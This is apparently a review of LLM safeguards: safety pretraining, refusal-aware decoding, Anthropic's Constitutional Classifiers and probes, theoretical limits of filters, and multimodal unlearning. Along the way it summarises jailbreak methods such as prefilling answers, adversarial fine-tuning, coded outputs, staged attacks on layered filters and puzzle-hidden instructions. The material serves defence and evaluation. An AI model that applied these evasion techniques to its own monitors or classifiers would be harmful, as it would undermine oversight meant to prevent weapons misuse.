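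Because the cut is relative, SafeBeam discards half the candidates even when the answer is harmless, and keeps half even when all of them are dangerous. A later version also ends the answer if the model outputs the tag, and the operator can then substitute a refusal. SafeBeam is slower than ordinary beam search because it runs the model on every candidate, including those it discards.

### Attack success before and after fine-tuning

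Maini and colleagues tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics. The table gives attack success rates. The first row uses harmful text for the model to complete, and the other rows use harmful requests.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
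| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

All three versions looked safe after instruction tuning, but the differences reappeared after the models were trained on mathematics. *Safety Pretraining* describes the increase for its own models as marginal. That is hard to accept for the version without SafeBeam, where the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. The paper's headline reduction, from 38.8% to about 8%, reflects both the new data and the new decoding method.

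The tag had to be in the pretraining data for its effect to last through benign fine-tuning. When Maini and colleagues introduced it only during instruction tuning, the attack success rate after such fine-tuning was about 30%.

They also added the data changes one at a time and measured attack success after benign fine-tuning. Training only on documents with a score of 0 led to a higher attack success rate (43.8%) than training on the raw data (38.8%). Adding the rewritten documents lowered the rate to 33.6%, and adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%. Adding moral education lowered it to 23.0% in the paper's chart, or 20.0% in its text. On either figure, moral education helped less than the rewritten documents or the refusals, although the paper credits it with the largest gain.

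The average score on nine general benchmarks hardly changed, from 42.8% with raw data to 42.9% with the full set of data changes. But these models are weak, scoring 27% to 29% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. Guessing would score about 25%, so the test could hardly have detected a loss of knowledge.

### When to introduce the safety data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained more models of the same size on 600 billion tokens each. They added the rewritten documents, refusals and tagged passages at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model was trained only on safe text.

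With ordinary sampling, starting the intervention after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the safest models after pretraining and instruction tuning, and the model with the 20% start remained safest after benign fine-tuning. The model that saw only safe text was the least safe after pretraining. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best on all three tests. Probes separated safe text from harmful text most accurately in the models that had seen tags from the start, which suggests longer exposure made the tag a more reliable signal.

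The exception was prompts that an automated search had optimised for each model. SafeBeam did best against these with a 20% or 60% start. Timing made no clear difference against them under ordinary sampling.

A model that starts on safety data later also sees less of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer. This is evidence against quantity as the only cause, but quantity alone could still explain the results if a moderate amount works best. The error ranges come from sampling the same models repeatedly, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the team pretrained the models again. Neither SafeLM study tested adversarial fine-tuning.

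### Removing knowledge and shaping behaviour

The poor results from safe text alone need not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering worked, because the studies measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* measured knowledge, by checking whether a model could answer technical questions correctly, while the SafeLM studies measured behaviour, by checking whether a model went along with harmful requests. A model that knows the facts can refuse, and one that lacks them can still comply, since a judge can count an answer as compliance even when its facts are wrong.

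A developer can keep a model from learning rare facts by leaving out the documents that contain them. This doesn't work for compliance, which a model can pick up from almost any examples of following instructions, so the developer has to add examples of different behaviour. SafeLM's rewriting step is designed to keep the facts, which makes sense for the history of lynching but not for a method of making a virus more dangerous. A developer could reasonably filter out the virology and rewrite the history in the same training set.

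### Learning from toxic text

Some exposure to toxic text may also make it easier to steer a model away from it. A language model represents more features than its layers have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measure this for a feature *i* as

*E<sub>i</sub>* = max<sub>*j* ≠ *i*</sub> |*v<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*|

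where each *v* is a vector of length one in a feature's direction. If the direction for toxicity has a dot product of 0.8 with the direction for harmless slang, moving the representation one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from slang. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a feature overlapped less with others when it was more common in the training data.

Li and colleagues then trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They steered the finished models away from toxicity by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens. The table compares clean data with a mixture with 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means worse prediction of ordinary text.

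| Steering | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Weak steering of the model trained with 4chan text gave less toxic output than strong steering of the model trained without it, and did much less damage to ordinary text. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, also worked better on models exposed to 4chan text, with toxicity of 27.45 at 10% 4chan text and 38.86 without any.

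In the same study, the exposed model was more toxic without steering, and its advantage under steering shrank when 4chan text exceeded 10% of the data. Exposure improved the results of ordinary supervised fine-tuning by less than two points. Optimised attacks succeeded on 82% of requests to the exposed model and 80% of those to the clean one. Strong steering cut these rates to 38.5% and 46%, a difference of 15 requests out of 200.

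A model doesn't always need to see unsafe text in training to learn to refuse. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more easily than unfiltered ones. Exposure probably matters more for insults and threats, which have a less distinctive vocabulary.

### Why the first few tokens matter

SafeLM became less safe after a little fine-tuning on mathematics, which fits a wider pattern. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models and found that safety training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. Base models could appear safe without safety training if their answers began with a refusal. For the base version of Llama 2 7B, starting answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

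When testers supplied the start of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. Adversarial fine-tuning also had its largest effect on the first tokens, and six steps of it raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Training concentrates on these tokens partly because the rest of a refusal is easy to predict. For a correct token with probability *p*, the training loss is −log *p*, and its gradient with respect to that token's score is

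*p* − 1

At the start of a refusal, *p* might be 0.05, which gives a strong gradient of −0.95. After an opening apology, *p* might be 0.95 for the next word, which gives a gradient of only −0.05. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this argument in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, for models that become almost certain of each later token. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, so real training should still change later tokens somewhat.

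Developers can extend safety training past the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues did so by training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages increased the average drop in the log probability of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. But *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

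### Temperature and refusals

If safety depends on a few opening tokens, the rule that picks them matters a great deal. At temperature *T*, a token with original probability *p<sub>i</sub>* gets the new probability

*p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup>

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and with compliance 1% of the time. At *T* = 2, the formula takes the square root of each probability, so the probability of compliance rises to 0.1 / (0.995 + 0.1), or about 9%.

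Real models show a similar but uneven effect. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, varying the temperature and random seed. When only the seed changed, the judged decision differed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Yet the rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%), perhaps because some answers became less coherent.

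Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven models on prompts that each model refused when it always chose the most probable token. Sampling at temperatures up to 2 preserved 91.9% of those refusals on average. With ten tries, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal.

Their remedy first generates the start of the model's most probable answer. If that opening matches a known refusal, the system completes and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the text and samples normally. This preserved 98.3% of refusals and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for other prompts. It adds no protection when the model's most probable answer complies with an unsafe request.

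### Watching the answer without tags

Other decoding safeguards estimate risk without a special tag. According to Howard and colleagues, SafeDecoding shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens towards those given by a safety-trained copy of the model. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the model's representations throughout the answer and needs no separate safety model.

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, apply the idea to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Before each token, a linear classifier reads the final layer and estimates the risk that the answer is about to become unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the system switches on a LoRA correction in five middle layers:

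*W<sub>t</sub>* = *W* + *g<sub>t</sub>*(α/*r*)*BA*

Here *g<sub>t</sub>* is 1 when the correction is on and 0 when it is off, and α/*r* is a fixed scale. The estimate comes too late to affect the token the model is about to pick, so an alarm at token 20 turns the correction on for tokens 21 to 28, or longer if the alarm repeats. Ma and colleagues trained the correction on unsafe answers that they cut off just before the first risky token and continued with a short change of direction and a safe reply.

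On Qwen3.5-9B, SafeRI raised the average score on five safety tests from 86.56 to 88.88, while general ability fell from 67.85 to 67.64. Applying the correction all the time gave a safety score of 89.41 but reduced general ability to 60.44. It also lowered the score on XSTest, which penalises needless refusals, from 90.50 to 81.33, whereas SafeRI left that score unchanged.

The gain depends on the settings. With a 12-token correction window instead of eight, safety was 86.54, no better than the original model. Ma and colleagues chose the window and the threshold using many of the same tests they report, so the main result may be slightly optimistic. SafeRI also did little against an attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure, reducing the attack's success rate within ten tries only from 25.31% to 24.06%. On 20 harmful examples, SafeRI took 19% longer to answer than the original model,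 even though its answers were shorter.

Because SafeRI monitors the answer, it can in principle respond to harmful requests in text or images. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) found that its own check during decoding also distinguished image-based attacks from harmless inputs on three vision-language models.

### Who controls the sampling

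Whoever runs the model decides whether to use any of these methods, as with guided denoising in image generators. If the host controls decoding, SafeBeam can protect a hosted SafeLM even after a customer fine-tunes it, so the 8.3% figure applies. The 23.0% figure applies to downloaded weights, because anyone who has them can use ordinary sampling.

A hosted service can also give customers some of this control. Many let customers set the temperature, and Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic let customers supply the opening words of Claude's answer. A provider can restrict both options, but keeping the settings secret is harder. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, cites research in which people with ordinary access to a service cheaply worked out its decoding method and settings. The survey also warns that attackers can reverse methods such as SafeDecoding to produce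 harmful answers, though they would need control of the token probabilities.

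## Input and output classifiers around Claude

A company that hosts its model can put separate classifiers around it without changing decoding, much as image services check prompts and finished pictures. Anthropic published a design of this kind, Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025 and a version that uses much less compute in January 2026. Both try to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main target is the universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many correct answers, and a beginner can't tell which answers are wrong, so an attack that works only occasionally is much less useful.

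### Training examples from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the classifiers should allow and block. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training then writes questions that fall under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team translates and paraphrases these examples, adds known jailbreaks, and uses a model to generate new ones. The classifiers also train on ordinary harmless conversations so that they learn not to flag them. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data.

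Both classifiers are fine-tuned language models. One judges the prompt. The other judges the answer as it streams to the user, so after every token it has to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer there. For an answer of *T* tokens, the training loss is

*L* = λ*L*<sub>next</sub> + Σ<sub>*t*=1…*T*</sub> *L*<sub>label</sub>(*y*, *p<sub>t</sub>*)

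Here *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the estimate after *t* tokens. *L*<sub>label</sub> is −log *p<sub>t</sub>* if the answer is harmful and −log(1 − *p<sub>t</sub>*) if it isn't. *L*<sub>next</sub> is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from an ordinary language model, and λ sets its weight. If the estimates for a harmful answer go from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, *L*<sub>label</sub> is 2.30, 0.69 and 0.11, so training pushes the classifier to flag harmful answers early. During training, the team gradually replaced each estimate with the highest estimate so far, because the system can't restart an answer it has stopped.

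### The 2025 tests

Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, to invite 405 people to attack a prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten set questions about weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. A language model compared each answer with those of an unguarded model, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

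None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that scored points but weren't very useful. One report seemed to break the system completely because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

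The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which was far too strict for a real product. The team then trained smaller classifiers, with more detailed rules about harmless content, to block chemical-weapons questions. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its own safety training, and less than 5% with the classifiers added. The classifiers increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

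The low refusal rate and the thousands of hours of human testing therefore come from different systems. The 0.38-point figure also applies only to the chemical-weapons rules. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against safety training alone, 2% with a classifier on the prompt, and 0.5% with classifiers on both prompt and answer. Attacks succeeded only 16% of the time even against a model with no safeguards, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. The drop from 14% to 0.5% is still informative, but these prompts were a poor test of safety training.

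### Judging the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in later testing. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so the prompt looked benign. Others got answers in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier did not receive.

Disguises like these can also make the protected model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers its accuracy even less.

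The 2026 design replaces the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens, using the prompt as context. This needed no special training because the existing input classifier already performed the task well. But the exchange classifier uses 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger classifier must process every answer.

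Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by paying testers to attack them, this time with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate. That difference could be due to chance, because at the old rate 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The better argument for the exchange classifier is that it can use the rest of the exchange to identify what a coded answer refers to.

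### A cheap first stage

Most conversations are plainly harmless, so running an expensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front, at about a third of the cost, and sent only the exchanges it flagged to the larger one. That was about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost becomes

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

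and the small classifier accounts for about 77% of it. With newer models and more efficient software as well, the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier.

A flag from the first stage only triggers another check, so the developer can set that stage's threshold low without annoying many users. The threshold has to be low because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

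Testers in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to this system, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No single attack got answers to every question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. However, experts outside the programme, who were more skilled than its testers, did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results measure what one group found under one set of incentives.

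### A probe on Claude's own activations

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. Claude already computes activations for every token it writes. The probe joins those from all the layers into one long vector ψ and calculates

*z* = *w* · ψ + *b*

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A higher *z* means the exchange looks more harmful. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, this takes

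2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder than running it. The label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token, and a harmful exchange can open in exactly the same way as a harmless one. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to be suspicious of innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

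*w<sub>t</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>t</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> exp(*z<sub>s</sub>*)

If three tokens in a harmful exchange score −3, −1 and 2, their weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.6%, so the probe is barely penalised for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises a single confident false alarm. The scores are also averages over 16 tokens, so one odd token can't trigger an alarm by itself.

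The probe let through around 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. This was better than the small external classifier and almost as good as the larger one. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason to run a second classifier before refusing.

### Correlated misses

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, and the system blocks a request if either filter flags it. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

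0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

If they miss exactly the same requests, it is 10%, and the second filter adds nothing. For cases in between, with ρ as the correlation between their misses, the share is

0.01 + 0.09ρ

A correlation of 0.5 would let through 5.5%, so half of the benefit of independence is already gone by then.

Two language models fine-tuned on the same examples tend to learn the same clues and make the same mistakes. The probe learned from similar data but works from Claude's internal state. When ranking exchanges from the recorded attacks by how suspicious they were, two external classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with an external classifier. Adding the probe to the larger classifier also reduced successful attacks much more than adding the small external classifier did, even though the probe takes almost no compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights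 for each pair on the test data, which usually makes results look better than they should, but a plain average of the probe and classifier scores did nearly as well.

The deployed system doesn't use the simple rule in the example. When the probe flags an exchange, the external classifier scores it too, and the final score is

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55*z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45*z*<sub>classifier</sub>

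If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is 0.65. A strongly positive score from one, which indicates likely harm, can outweigh a mildly negative score from the other, but a strongly negative score can also cancel a positive one.

Low correlation between filters on recorded attacks doesn't guarantee that they will stop someone searching for prompts that get past all of them at once. In 2025, researchers raised the attack success rate against a different layered pipeline from 0% to 71% by attacking its layers in stages.

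### Robustness, refusals and cost in 2026

The table compares the four systems. Compute is the extra computation for the safeguards, relative to the old pair of classifiers.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
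| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate for the final version comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this version, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

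The final system clearly uses much less computation. Its gain in robustness over the previous version is unclear, because at that version's rate 198,000 queries would have produced fewer than two vulnerabilities on average. Its refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuilt version of the older design. That is a smaller drop than their comparison with the 0.38% from 2025 suggests, and two of the systems in the table refused less than the final one.

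### Classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Refusal rates also depend on how much a developer decides to block. When Anthropic launched the more capable Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it chose to block almost all biology questions. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills, so users still got an answer. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In testing, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

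Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but its announcement doesn't include an attack success rate. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains a poor tool for professional biologists without special access.

Anthropic also runs classifiers on Fable 5 to detect dangerous cybersecurity requests, and has drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. SecurityWeek reported that a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards soon after its release, and that Anthropic disputed the claim.

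Since June 2026, Claude has also assessed its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each response, and the model's output indicates whether the conversation involves possible harm, what kind, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

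Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which can be wrong too. A 1% false-positive rate would be too high for automatic blocking on a service this large, but can work for choosing what to review. Self-assessment comes too late to stop the answer it assesses. It is mainly useful because it catches things other methods miss. Zhang and colleagues report that it found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not caught.

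### What no external filter can guarantee

Better classifiers can lower the miss rate, but there are theoretical reasons to doubt that any external filter can reach zero. One is Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this to language models that write code. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly hold for real computers, but antivirus software struggles with much the same problem.

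Another argument by Glukhov and colleagues does cover answers of limited length. They assume that a model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter sees only the answer and doesn't know the code. Any string of text could then stand for a forbidden one, so the filter has to block everything or allow everything. This proof doesn't cover an exchange classifier, which also sees the prompt that sets up the code.

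A person could also request harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. No filter that judges one conversation at a time can detect the combined request. But the person must know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, and beginners often don't. In the extreme case, even a system that allows only two different answers could leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations, and a company that monitors accounts would have a good chance of noticing. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

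Cryptography gives a different kind of limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no fast filter on prompts can work. Their proof hides a harmful instruction inside an innocent-looking prompt and locks it with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solution to a standard puzzle is

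*r*<sup>(2<sup>*t*</sup>)</sup> mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two secret primes and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The solver starts with *r* and has to square it *t* times. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With primes 7 and 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the exponent is 1,024. The maker divides it by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder of 4, and gets 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 at once. The solver needs ten squarings to reach the same number. With very large primes and a large *t*, a model might have time to solve the puzzle while a much faster filter does not.

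The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It also uses a model built to look for these puzzles and follow the instructions in them. It therefore shows that some model can defeat every fast prompt filter, but not that Claude can. Ball and colleagues respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks.

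The paper proves a similar result for filters on answers, which fail even when they run longer than the model. But the harm in that proof depends on a hidden property of the answer that neither the model nor the filter can check. The paper accepts that filtering answers is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Plain weapon instructions are much closer to that case than a business plan with subtle bad effects.

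These results rule out a general guarantee from external filters, but filters could still stop most attacks or make them require more time and resources. The results don't apply to methods that use the model's internals, such as probes. A probe might detect a hidden instruction once the model has decoded it, though none of the theorems shows that it will.

### When the model changes or leaves the server

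An external classifier is a separate program, so on a hosted service it stays in place when the developer updates the model or a customer fine-tunes it. Benign fine-tuning that weakens the model's refusals doesn't change the classifier's weights. A probe is less portable because it depends on one model's activations. The developer should test it again, and perhaps retrain it, whenever that model's weights change.

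An attacker can still use fine-tuning to change the model's output into something the classifier doesn't recognise. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning of the protected model got past Constitutional Classifiers without the usual loss of ability. A company that sells fine-tuning therefore also needs to check the training jobs it accepts.

Filters also work only where they are switched on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access. One internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so neither could back up the other. Anthropic later had a model search the 133 million exchanges, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that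 didn't come from its own teams or deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

If a developer releases the weights, every new operator is in the same position as those contractor platforms. The developer can publish the classifier and the probe alongside the model, but operators can run the model without them.

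## Unlearning in models that read both text and images

Unlearning changes a model's weights, so the safeguard doesn't depend on an operator keeping a filter switched on. But many models now accept images as well as text, and an edit that works on typed questions may fail when the same question comes with a picture. Two studies reached different results on whether text-only unlearning carries over to images. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, found that unlearning with text protected models well against images, while unlearning with images protected them less well against text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, found that text-only unlearning carried over poorly to images.

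### Three ways to join an image encoder to a language model

A vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, and a language model, which writes the answer. The encoder's vectors don't match the ones the language model uses for words, so the developer adds fusion layers to connect the two. Balaji and colleagues tested one model of each common design:

- LLaVA-1.5 uses projection. A small two-layer network converts the image vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model reads them alongside the typed text.
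- InstructBLIP uses a query transformer. It has 32 learned query vectors, which gather information from the picture. The language model receives only the 32 results, however detailed the picture is.
- IDEFICS uses gated cross-attention. Extra layers throughout the language model look up image information while it processes the text.

In the gated design, each extra layer changes the text's representation *h* to

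*h′* = *h* + tanh(*a*) × Attention(*h*, image)

where training sets the number *a*. If *a* is 0, the layer ignores the picture.

### Asking about a landmark by name or by picture

A user can ask when the Eiffel Tower was built, or upload a photograph of it and ask when "this tower" was built. To answer the second question, the model must first recognise the tower and then recall the date. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim et al., 2026) tested four recent models on questions like the second. On average, 76.3% of the errors came from misrecognising what was in the picture, and naming it in the question fixed 84.9% of those.

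A wrong answer about a photograph is weak evidence that unlearning has removed a fact from a model. The model may no longer recognise a tower in the photograph but still give its date correctly when the question names the tower.

A model can also process a question about a pictured thing differently from a question that names it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Late to Recall* that language models look up facts about a named thing partly in their early layers. LLaVA models recognise a pictured thing only in the middle or later layers, after that lookup would normally happen. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 19% of factual questions correctly, even for pictures it had identified, while its original language model answered 30% correctly when given the name. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B recognised pictured things earlier and lost little or no accuracy.

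### Unlearning harmful answers with text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, reasoned that every input to a vision-language model ends up in the language model, so unlearning there might cover images too. They trained LoRA corrections for LLaVA's language model and froze the rest. Balaji and colleagues later used the same loss:

*L* = −0.5*L*<sub>harm</sub> + *L*<sub>refuse</sub> + *L*<sub>keep</sub>

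*L*<sub>harm</sub> is the usual prediction loss on a harmful answer. It has a minus sign, so training makes the answer less likely. *L*<sub>refuse</sub> is the prediction loss on a refusal of the same request, and *L*<sub>keep</sub> measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts have moved from the original model's. If the three losses start at 2, 3 and 0, the total is 2. If training changes them to 6, 0.5 and 0.1, the total falls to −2.4. *L*<sub>harm</sub> can rise without limit, so *L*<sub>keep</sub> is needed to stop training from ruining ordinary answers.

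On LLaVA-1.5, text unlearning cut the success rate of one set of image-based attacks from 75.7% to 7.5% and of another from 37.5% to 1.8%. Unlearning with images cut the rates to 28.5% and 21.0%, and took 14.7 hours compared with 2.2 hours for text unlearning.

Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that image data offers no extra benefit, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images, because the text data covered many kinds of harm and the image data came from one small collection. The variety of the data may have mattered more than whether it was text or images. When they instead trained the model to refuse requests from a more varied image collection, attacks succeeded 7.9% and 6.8% of the time, much closer to the text result.

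### Harmful requests in both directions

For text unlearning, Balaji and colleagues trained on 1,500 harmful text examples and tested with 500 images. For image unlearning, they trained on 1,500 attacks that combined text and images, and tested with 72 typed requests. The table shows how often LlamaGuard 4, a safety classifier, flagged the answers as unsafe.

| Model | Image requests, before and after text unlearning | Text requests, before and after image unlearning |
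|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.8%, 0.4% | 36.1%, 13.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 12.4%, 0.0% | 15.3%, 2.8% |
| IDEFICS | 0.3%, 0.0% | 31.9%, 9.7% |

LLaVA's 13.9% is ten of the 72 requests. Balaji and colleagues think InstructBLIP did better because its 32 query vectors closely link text and images. That's possible, but the three models also have different image encoders, and with only one model per design, we can't tell whether the fusion layers made the difference.

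The two columns aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different harmful training examples and different test requests for each. The image test was also unusual because each image showed a harmful request in writing, so the model had to read words rather than recognise an object.

Balaji and colleagues then made 90 new images of written requests in 11 styles, including fiction and other languages. Between 58% and 69% of the text-unlearned models' answers contained none of 28 common refusal phrases. Balaji and colleagues describe this as recovery of most of the suppressed behaviour. LlamaGuard flagged fewer answers: 16.3% for LLaVA, 19.2% for InstructBLIP and 39.4% for IDEFICS.

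Neither measure is reliable here. The phrase list counts an answer as a successful attack even if the model only repeats the question. LlamaGuard missed 74% of the unsafe answers from unlearned models in a sample that three people labelled.

The new images got past the safeguard more often than the old ones. Writing the request in a picture can't be the whole reason, since the earlier test did that too, so the new wording probably mattered. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the picture, Balaji and colleagues would have had to type the same 90 requests as text.

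Image generators have a related problem, where words meant only for a sign can change the rest of the scene.

### Which part of the model to edit

Balaji and colleagues also repeated image unlearning with the LoRA corrections in different parts of each model. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of answers without a refusal phrase, and the second is the share that LlamaGuard flagged. The last column shows accuracy on ordinary questions about images.

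| Model | Part edited | Image attacks | Text requests | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 64.1%, 51.1% | 73.6%, 36.1% | 75.9% |
| | Vision encoder | 59.9%, 45.7% | 73.6%, 36.1% | 75.3% |
| | Fusion layers | 41.3%, 36.3% | 73.6%, 36.1% | 75.3% |
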